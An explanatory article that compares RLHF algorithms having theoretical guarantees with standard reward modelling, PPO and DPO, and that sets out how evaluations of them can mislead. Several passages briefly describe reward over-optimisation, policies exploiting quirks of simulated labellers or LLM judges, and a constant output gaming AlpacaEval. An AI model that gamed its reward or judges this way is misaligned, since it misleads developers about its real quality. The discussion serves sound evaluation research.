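# How well RLHF algorithms with theoretical guarantees perform on language models, compared with standard reward modelling

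## The standard pipeline and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use many of these choices to train the model to produce the kind of response people pick. The method suits goals like helpfulness or tone, which are hard to define with a scoring formula but which most people can judge by comparing two responses.

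The usual procedure has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, to the recorded choices. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Since about 2023, theorists have proposed many alternatives, called "provably efficient" algorithms, with theorems that bound either the number of comparisons the algorithm needs or the distance between the trained model and the best possible one, under stated assumptions. Whether such a theorem has any practical benefit on an actual language model is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the theorem bounds and what it assumes.

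### From comparisons to a trained model

The pipeline starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. Theorists treat the model as a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ for each prompt $x$. The starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the pipeline described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a labeller marks one as the winner $y_w$ and the other as the loser $y_l$.

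Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of one response beating another is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

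Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance. Only the difference in rewards enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) then picks the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimising the negative log-likelihood over the $n$ recorded comparisons:

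$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \; -\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

When the reward model gives both responses in a pair the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if the model scores the preferred response 3 points higher and rises to 3.05 if it scores the rejected response 3 points higher, so confident mistakes dominate the total. The reward model is usually a copy of the starting language model with an extra linear layer on top that outputs a single number.

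The second stage trains the policy to earn high estimated reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty discourages such responses because the reward model was trained on responses from the reference policy and may be badly wrong about others. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers usually optimise the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses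 from the current policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard pipeline, which is the baseline for the newer algorithms, therefore consists of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model by maximum likelihood and then optimising the policy against it with a KL penalty.

The objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy reweights the reference policy:

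$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy produces the better one 1% of the time, and its reward is higher by 1. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of the better response rise by a factor of $e$, which brings its probability to about 2.7%. At $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, and the probability becomes 99.6%. A small $\beta$ thus lets the policy favour responses that the reference policy rarely produces, but it also amplifies the effect of any mistakes in $r$. With real text, nobody can evaluate the formula directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, so the pipeline needs PPO.

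### DPO as the same fit in other parameters

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the negative log-likelihood gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

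$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

This is the earlier reward-model loss with $r$ replaced by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The policy also serves as the reward model, so one round of supervised training replaces both stages. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, every reward function can be written in this form, up to a prompt-dependent constant that can't be identified from comparisons. DPO is therefore maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, just as the reward-model stage is, and an algorithm that improves on the likelihood fit in one form often has a version in the other.

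The equivalence holds when both networks can represent any function, but not when their classes are restricted. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* shows that, for rewards linear in one set of features and policies log-linear in another, the pipeline's error depends on the number of reward features, while DPO's depends on the number of policy features. If the reward has fewer features than the policy and data are scarce, fitting the reward first has the better error bound.

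### Suboptimality, regret and two kinds of efficiency

Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy's responses. The suboptimality gap of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, or sometimes any policy one cares to compare against. Some theorems subtract the KL charge from both terms. A typical result reads: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ once the data set has $n$ comparisons. The required $n$ is the sample complexity, and it usually grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

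This measure fits offline RLHF, where training uses a fixed set of comparisons. In online RLHF, the model keeps writing new responses during training and labellers keep comparing them, so theorists often add up the gaps over $T$ rounds to get the regret, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi_t)$. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so a regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) averages the rewards of both responses in each comparison before computing the gap, because a user of a deployed system has to read both.

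Both quantities are in units of a true reward that nobody observes. A small gap also doesn't imply that an algorithm runs quickly. An algorithm is statistically efficient if it needs few labels and computationally efficient if it needs little time and memory, and many algorithms are only one of these. For example, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a sample bound for XPO, an online variant of DPO with an extra term that makes the policy try uncertain responses. The bound holds for the policy that exactly minimises the loss in each round. The extra term makes that loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, so gradient descent may not find the minimum, and the search probably gets harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is the regime where exploration matters most. In the linear setting that Li and colleagues study, one maximum likelihood fit to $T$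 comparisons takes time of order $T\log T$, and refitting after every new label takes order $T^2 \log T$.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, count queries to human evaluators separately from the model outputs the algorithm samples, because human labels are far harder to obtain. Under their reduction, the algorithm requests a comparison only when the reward functions still consistent with the data disagree.

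### Coverage

Nearly every offline bound contains a number for how well the data represent the responses that a policy would give. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data set. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

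It equals 1 when $\pi$ and $\mu$ coincide and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the data seldom contain. A guarantee under single-policy coverage involves only $C^{\pi^*}$, the coefficient of the one good policy in the comparison. A guarantee under all-policy coverage involves $\max_{\pi} C^{\pi}$ over every policy that the algorithm could output. (Theorists also say "concentrability" for coverage.)

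In a simple example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, which appear in the data with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. A has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The best policy always answers A, and its coefficient is $1/0.5 = 2$. The all-policy coefficient is $1/0.001 = 1000$, set by the policy that always answers C. Since the required sample size typically grows in proportion to the coefficient, a guarantee based on the all-policy coefficient requires 500 times as many comparisons as one based on the best policy's coefficient.

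The large number reflects a real danger. A data set of 1,000 comparisons contains C about twice. If C appears in two comparisons with A or B, it wins both by luck roughly one time in seven, and maximum likelihood then gives it the highest reward the model can express. A policy trained on that estimate with a light KL penalty will answer C. The learned reward goes up while the average true reward falls from 0.5, its level in the data, to 0, which is a simple example of over-optimisation. An algorithm with a single-policy guarantee has to avoid this failure, usually by pessimism, which penalises responses for which the data provide little evidence.

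*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) points out that single-policy coverage also keeps the trained policy from being much worse than the reference policy it started from, because the reference policy has a coefficient of 1 if it wrote the data. The paper adds that guarantees without pessimism typically scale with the all-policy coefficient. For text, that coefficient is too large for the guarantee to be useful. If a policy may give any answer, the coefficient is at least the number of possible responses, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Even the single-policy coefficient can be large. It is about 38,000 for a policy that always writes one particular 100-token answer, if the reference policy would choose each token with probability 0.9.

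DPO and the pipeline also differ in the coverage they need, although they share a likelihood. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the data set, so it can stay the same when the policy moves probability onto a response that the reference policy never produces. PPO samples from the policy as it trains and penalises such a response directly. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO needs data covering all policies to guarantee that it reaches the best one, while for the pipeline it is enough that the data cover every policy within some KL distance of the reference. It is less clear how much this weaker requirement helps, because the paper also shows that a policy close to the reference in KL can still have an exponentially large coverage ratio.

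In practice, researchers usually cannot compute these coefficients. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a public preference data set with about 64,000 prompts. Its responses came from a pool of different models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4, so $\mu$ is unknown.

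### Why the bounds explode with the reward range

Most bounds contain another factor, exponential in $R_{\max}$, the largest difference between the rewards of two responses. It comes from the shape of the logistic function. Comparisons reveal probabilities of winning, and the theorems are about rewards. Converting a small error in probability into an error in reward means dividing by the slope of $\sigma$ at the reward gap $z$, that is, multiplying by

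$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 22,028 |

At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. If a labeller compares the pair 10,000 times, the worse response will probably never win, and in that case the results look the same as for a gap of 20.

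This is a problem when the data compare good responses only with bad ones, because those comparisons reveal little about which good response is better. Suppose two responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and each faces an opponent with reward 0. They win 99.9955% and 99.988% of the time, and telling those rates apart takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, which a couple of dozen comparisons are enough to show. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of online algorithms that always draw the second response from the reference policy, because the outcomes become nearly certain as the trained policy improves. The paper also notes that near-certain preferences are common in practice, for instance when a question has a single correct answer.

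The effect on the theorems is drastic. For a pessimistic variant of DPO, Huang and colleagues proved that, up to a constant and with a suitable $\beta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward gaps that those policies can imply. Put in a modest $R_{\max}$ of 5, a $V_{\max}$ of 10, the coefficient of 2 from the example above and a target gap of 0.1. The required $n$ comes to about ten trillion comparisons, still to be multiplied by $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$. A bound of this size does not predict how the algorithm will do on 60,000 comparisons. What it can do is rank algorithms by how their needs grow, for example with single-policy coverage against all-policy coverage.

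Theorists disagree about how much of this exponential dependence is unavoidable. Xie and colleagues called it intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and found it in all earlier guarantees. Chen and colleagues then gave an online algorithm whose sample complexity is only polynomial in $R_{\max}$, by measuring regret in win probability and regularly replacing the opponent. For offline data, Barla and colleagues still describe the exponential factor as conjectured to be unavoidable, but the exponent varies. Their sample size grows as $e^{R_{\max}}$, compared with $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in the bound above. Some lower limit on the slope seems necessary. Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify without one. With a minimum slope of $\alpha$, their method needs a number of human queries proportional to $1/\alpha^2$.

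At least one study has measured the slope in real training. Li and colleagues trained a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, with the UltraFeedback data. The largest inverse slope they computed during training was 171.62 ± 85.49, which corresponds to a reward gap of a little over 5. The worst pairs therefore carried about forty times the penalty of an evenly matched pair. This is a serious loss of information, but the inverse slope is still far below the millions that a pessimistic choice of $R_{\max}$ would put into a bound.

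### What the theorems assume

The same few assumptions recur across this literature, and language models strain them to very different degrees.

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. This rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as the reason for treating preferences as a game instead. The assumption concerns the labellers, so whether it fails depends on who or what supplies the labels.
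- Rewards are linear in fixed features: $r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top\theta$, with $\phi$ known and only $\theta$ to learn. Li and colleagues get $\phi$ by cutting the last layer off a pre-trained model, which leaves 4,096 features. Ordinary reward-model training breaks this assumption outright, because it changes the layers underneath and the features move.
- Prompts and responses form a table, with a separate entry to learn for each. The bound of Barla and colleagues is of this kind and grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. A language model does have finitely many responses up to any given length, but with $10^{500}$ of them the bound is empty. A table also leaves out generalisation from one response to similar ones, on which language models depend entirely.
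- The class of candidate rewards or policies is finite. Xie and colleagues adopt this for simplicity and note that standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes. It remains common, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still assumes it. Taken literally it is true of any model on a computer. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ settings, and the natural logarithm of that, which is what enters the bound, is about 89 billion. Finer ways of counting might bring the figure down a great deal, though nobody knows by how much for a real network.
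- The class contains the right answer, a condition known as realisability. A large network may come close to satisfying it, but there is no way to check, since the true reward is unknown. The consequences of failure depend on the method. In the linear setting of *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, a true reward outside the assumed class leaves the standard pipeline with a constant error that no amount of data removes, whereas a suitable choice of $\beta$ lets DPO's error keep shrinking, provided that the best KL-regularised policy is still in its class.

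## How the comparisons are designed and what can mislead

The theorems bound a gap in true reward, which nobody can observe for a real language model, so experimenters have to measure something else. Developers want a model whose answers people have good reason to prefer, and the tests below are ordered from least to most informative about that goal. For checking a theorem, the order is nearly the reverse, because experimenters can compute the gap only in an artificial problem.

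### Artificial problems

A synthetic bandit has a few invented prompts and responses and a reward function written by the experimenter. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, built one with eight prompts and eight responses, and their comparisons covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were absent from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used a reward model with similar errors, but its KL penalty kept the probability of such responses low. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a bandit to show over-optimisation. The reward model ranks the starting policy's responses well but loses accuracy as the policy moves away, and the true reward rises and then falls.

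Experiments like these show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it matters in a language model, because the experimenter decides how sparse the data are. If the bandit also satisfies every assumption of the theorem, a win for the new algorithm adds little to the proof. The result would be more interesting if the algorithm lost, since that would suggest that the constants hidden in the bound matter even in a toy problem.

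### Reward-model accuracy and the trained policy

The next test uses real text but doesn't involve training a policy. Experimenters hold back some comparisons and count how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. This accuracy is a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality, though it takes little compute to measure and seems like a natural measure for an algorithm that is supposed to estimate reward better.

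Benchmark accuracy does predict well how reward models perform in one use, best-of-N sampling, where the reward model chooses the best of N responses from a language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. Benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

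With PPO, the relationship nearly disappeared. Malik and colleagues trained one 8B policy against each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about the same result when they were built on the same line of language models as the policy and trained on similar prompts. Reward models from a different line often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top scores. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. When they replaced a reward model that scored 61.0 on the original RewardBench with one that scored 79.8, the policy's average over their evaluation suite went from 62.2 to 61.6.

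Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. PPO and its relatives learn from differences between the scores of responses that the policy samples. If the reward model gives all the likely responses nearly the same score, there is almost nothing to learn from, even when it ranks them perfectly. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

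$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(x,y)]\big],$$

and Razin and colleagues proved that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. Putting reward models on a common scale doesn't remove the problem, because the large differences may all lie among responses that the policy almost never writes.

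Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B model against six reward models, using another reward model to provide the "true" reward. Five of the six differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. The sixth was artificial, with perfect accuracy and low reward variance. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues caution that its sign depends on which reward models are compared. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse.

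In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 13 reward models and four language models. They also tried a refined accuracy measure that doesn't penalize errors on responses scoring below the policy's average, since training makes those responses less likely anyway. The refined measure usually predicted the policy's gain better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

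DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss on held-out pairs serves the same purpose and is no better a guide to how well the trained model performs. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of five sizes under many settings. The rank correlation between low held-out loss and good chat scores was 0.18. A better fit to held-out comparisons is therefore, on its own, decent evidence that a method will help with best-of-N sampling but weak evidence for anything else.

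### Judges, benchmarks and human raters

Training a policy and comparing its responses with a baseline's is a better test, but something has to judge them. Many experiments use a simulated labeller during training, and some use the same labeller to score the result. This comes close to testing the theorem, because the labeller's reward is the true reward by construction, and it is a fair way to test whether an algorithm reaches a given target with fewer labels. But a policy can also score well by exploiting the labeller's quirks, and its win rate can rise even while its capabilities fall. A more efficient algorithm may simply learn to exploit those quirks sooner.

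A judge that wasn't used in training makes this less likely. The usual choice is AlpacaEval 2, in which a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with answers that the same GPT-4 wrote. Such judges favour longer answers, are affected by the order of the two responses, and tend to rate their own writing more highly. AlpacaEval corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression to the verdicts and predicting what they would be if both answers were equally long. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raises the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses, from 0.93 to 0.98. But that figure comes from ranking very different models, and two versions of one model trained with slightly different losses are much harder to rank. The corrected score can also be gamed. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues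 (2024) got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a program that gives the same irrelevant output to every prompt.

A second judge helps rule out quirks of the first. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges from different developers rank nine DPO settings, and the two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models with at least 1.7B parameters. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart, so rankings from experiments that use tiny models to save money may be noise. Even when two judges agree, they may share biases.

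Capability benchmarks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, do not depend on a judge's taste, but they measure something narrower than preference and often disagree with each other. In the same study, the average rank correlation between pairs of these benchmarks was between −0.10 and 0.27 depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for pairs of chat benchmarks. For the 4B model, the learning rate with the best average on capability benchmarks was five times the best one for chat. A lead on one capability benchmark may therefore be due mostly to the learning rate, but a fall across several is a good sign that training has damaged the model.

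Human evaluation is the test closest to the goal of RLHF. It is slow and expensive, which is why the other tests exist, and raters can be fooled. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which RLHF raised performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, but performance fell by 1.8 when measured against the true reward. The most convincing result would combine ratings from people with the time and knowledge to check answers with scores on benchmarks that have known answers.

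### Choosing the baseline

Most papers in this literature compare their algorithm with DPO, which is easy to run. A win over DPO doesn't imply a win over the standard pipeline with PPO, even though the two share a likelihood, because only PPO also learns from the policy's own responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an overview from 2026, connects this difference with DPO's weaker results.

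Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO using the same 13B starting model and the same data. Over five data sets, PPO's average across the evaluation suite was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2 it was 3.4 points higher, so a new algorithm that beats DPO by three points on AlpacaEval 2 may only have caught up with PPO. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments once they had identified the details it needs, including large batches and a slowly updated reference policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, likewise concludes that PPO can win when carefully tuned and that DPO is more stable and easier to tune. Comparing a new algorithm with badly tuned PPO is therefore no better than comparing it unfairly with DPO.

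The right baseline depends on what the new algorithm changes.

| What the algorithm changes | Baseline that isolates the change | What a win over offline DPO could also reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The loss on a fixed set of comparisons | Offline DPO with equal tuning | Little else |
| How the reward model is fitted | A maximum likelihood reward model with the same policy optimiser | Learning from the policy's own responses |
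| The policy optimiser | PPO with the same reward model | Having a reward model at all |
| Which responses get labelled online | Online DPO with the same number of new labels | Fresh labels on the policy's own responses |

Online DPO repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, has them labelled and runs DPO on the result. To show that an exploration bonus helps, a method has to outperform the same loop with the bonus set to zero. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a new policy optimiser and compares it with DPO, but acknowledges that the fair test is against PPO with the same reward model, prompts and generation budget.

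### Holding the rest equal

Even with the right baseline, the two arms of an experiment can differ in ways unrelated to the algorithm. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) lists what experimenters should match: preference pairs, training steps, generated tokens and queries to the judge. Preference pairs are the easiest of these to miscount, because a simulated labeller has usually been trained on a large set of comparisons of its own. An online algorithm that uses the labeller therefore benefits from data that an offline baseline lacks. Relabelling the offline data with the same labeller removes most of that advantage.

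Which method wins can also depend on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports win rates against the original Qwen instruction model, excluding ties. Starting from that model, DPO reached 46.9% and training directly on a reward reached 72.4%. After a round of supervised training on example answers, DPO led by 82.0% to 73.8%. With Gemma models, direct-reward training won from both starting points.

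Tuning effort is probably the largest hidden difference. For a 4B model, Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of 295 Elo points between the best and worst settings of DPO's learning rate and $\beta$, so the best version would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over its starting model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training. Good settings also did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or data sets. A baseline that uses settings from an earlier paper may therefore lose by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to its loss function. Equal tuning need not take much compute, because the first 20–30% of a training run already helps predict which settings will do well.

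New algorithms often have an extra parameter, which gives their designers more chances to find a setting that scores well. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which proves guarantees for its methods, changing one parameter of one method moved its AlpacaEval win rate from 2.4% to 23.5%. The researchers tried five values and kept the best. Choosing the best value on the test prompts also inflates its score. If five equally good settings had independent errors of 1.4 points each, the best would look about 1.6 points better than it is. The real inflation is smaller because the settings share the same prompts, so their errors are partly correlated. Tuning on a separate set of prompts avoids this inflation.

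The choice of checkpoint can mislead when an algorithm is designed to guard against over-optimisation. Suppose the baseline's true quality rises and then falls, while the new algorithm's rises and stays level. Comparing final checkpoints favours the new algorithm, perhaps unfairly, since a sensible developer would have stopped training the baseline early. Comparing each method's best checkpoint hides the new algorithm's advantage in avoiding the decline, and assumes that the developer can recognise the peak. It is better to report each method's quality across all checkpoints.

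### What happens when every loss gets the same tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, applied these rules to DPO and seven competing losses. In the latest version of the study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, every method starts from the same supervised model and trains on the same fixed comparisons. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no separate supervised stage and no $\beta$, so the researchers added both. They then searched over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method.

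Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning that, like DPO, they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning that they raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. The summary column below gives the share of 500 Reddit posts on which GPT-4o preferred a 3B model's summary to a reference summary. The other column gives an 8B model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

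| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods score within 2.4 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals extend up to two points either way, so SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is unconvincing. The evidence for a difference between pairwise and pointwise methods is stronger. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the pairwise-pointwise split gave the most extreme result on every metric for the 8B model, a p-value of 1/70 (about 0.014) for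 each. The results for the 3B model on general instructions were mixed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by shifting the scores of both responses to a prompt, which doesn't help rank them. Tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. Tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. The study covers only offline losses, so it doesn't test PPO or online DPO, and it relies heavily on GPT judges. For offline losses, its results are a strong reason to doubt a small reported lead over a DPO baseline that had less tuning.

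### How large a lead has to be

Some leads are too small for the test to detect at all. If a judge records a win or a loss on each of $n$ prompts, a win rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 40% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{805}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36.6% to 43.4%. AlpacaEval's judge gives fractional verdicts, which makes the error somewhat smaller. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 1.18 points for a DPO model with a 20.0% win rate, where the formula gives 1.41.

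If a new algorithm scores 41.5% and its baseline 40%, the lead is twelve prompts. If one treats the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.4 points, and more than half the time two equally good models would differ by at least 1.5 points.

Both models answered the same prompts, however, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using that fact. With a correlation $\rho$ between the two models' results across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

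$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ this comes to 1.7 points, still more than the lead. For the lead to reach conventional significance, $\rho$ has to be about 0.9, meaning the verdicts on the two models differ on fewer than 38 of the 805 prompts. At $\rho = 0.5$, reaching significance would take about 4,100 prompts. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the model's output.

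None of this accounts for variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, repeated one recipe with different random seeds and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance. If that ratio held for AlpacaEval, training noise alone would give the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 3.5 points, and detecting a lead of 1.5 points would take about twenty runs of each method. The ratio comes from a different task and may well be lower for DPO, but few papers measure it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that its main policy comparisons use one seed and that its intervals ignore both training noise and the selection of settings. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by contrast, treats each seed as one observation, no matter how many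 prompts the resulting model answers.

### Checking the code against the theorem

A fair and precise comparison can still be a test of the wrong algorithm. Theorems about RLHF often describe procedures that nobody can run on a language model, so the experiment uses an approximation. These questions help to show how far it has drifted:

- Does the code compute the uncertainty term in the theorem, or a substitute such as disagreement among a few reward models?
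- Does training change features that the theorem holds fixed?
- Does the theorem assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss?
- Who set the constants? A theorem may prescribe $\beta$ or the size of a bonus, while the experimenter tunes them. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, the best values differed between model families, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory leaves out optimisation and doesn't explain this.
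- How often do new labels arrive? Many online proofs update the policy after every comparison, and an experiment may use three large batches.
- Do the labels have the assumed noise? A simulated labeller that always picks the higher-scoring response does not follow the Bradley-Terry model with any finite reward range.
- Which policy does the guarantee cover? It may be an average over all rounds, or one drawn at random, when the experiment reports the last checkpoint.
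- What happens when the new term is set to zero and everything else stays the same? If the score barely changes, the gain came from somewhere else.

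## Replacing the maximum likelihood estimator

An algorithm can keep both stages of the standard pipeline and change only the method for fitting the reward model to the comparisons. One reason to do so is to reduce computation, since an online loop that refits by maximum likelihood has to reprocess a growing dataset. Another is that maximum likelihood assumes the labels and the Bradley-Terry model are correct, and either may be wrong.

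### One-pass reward modelling

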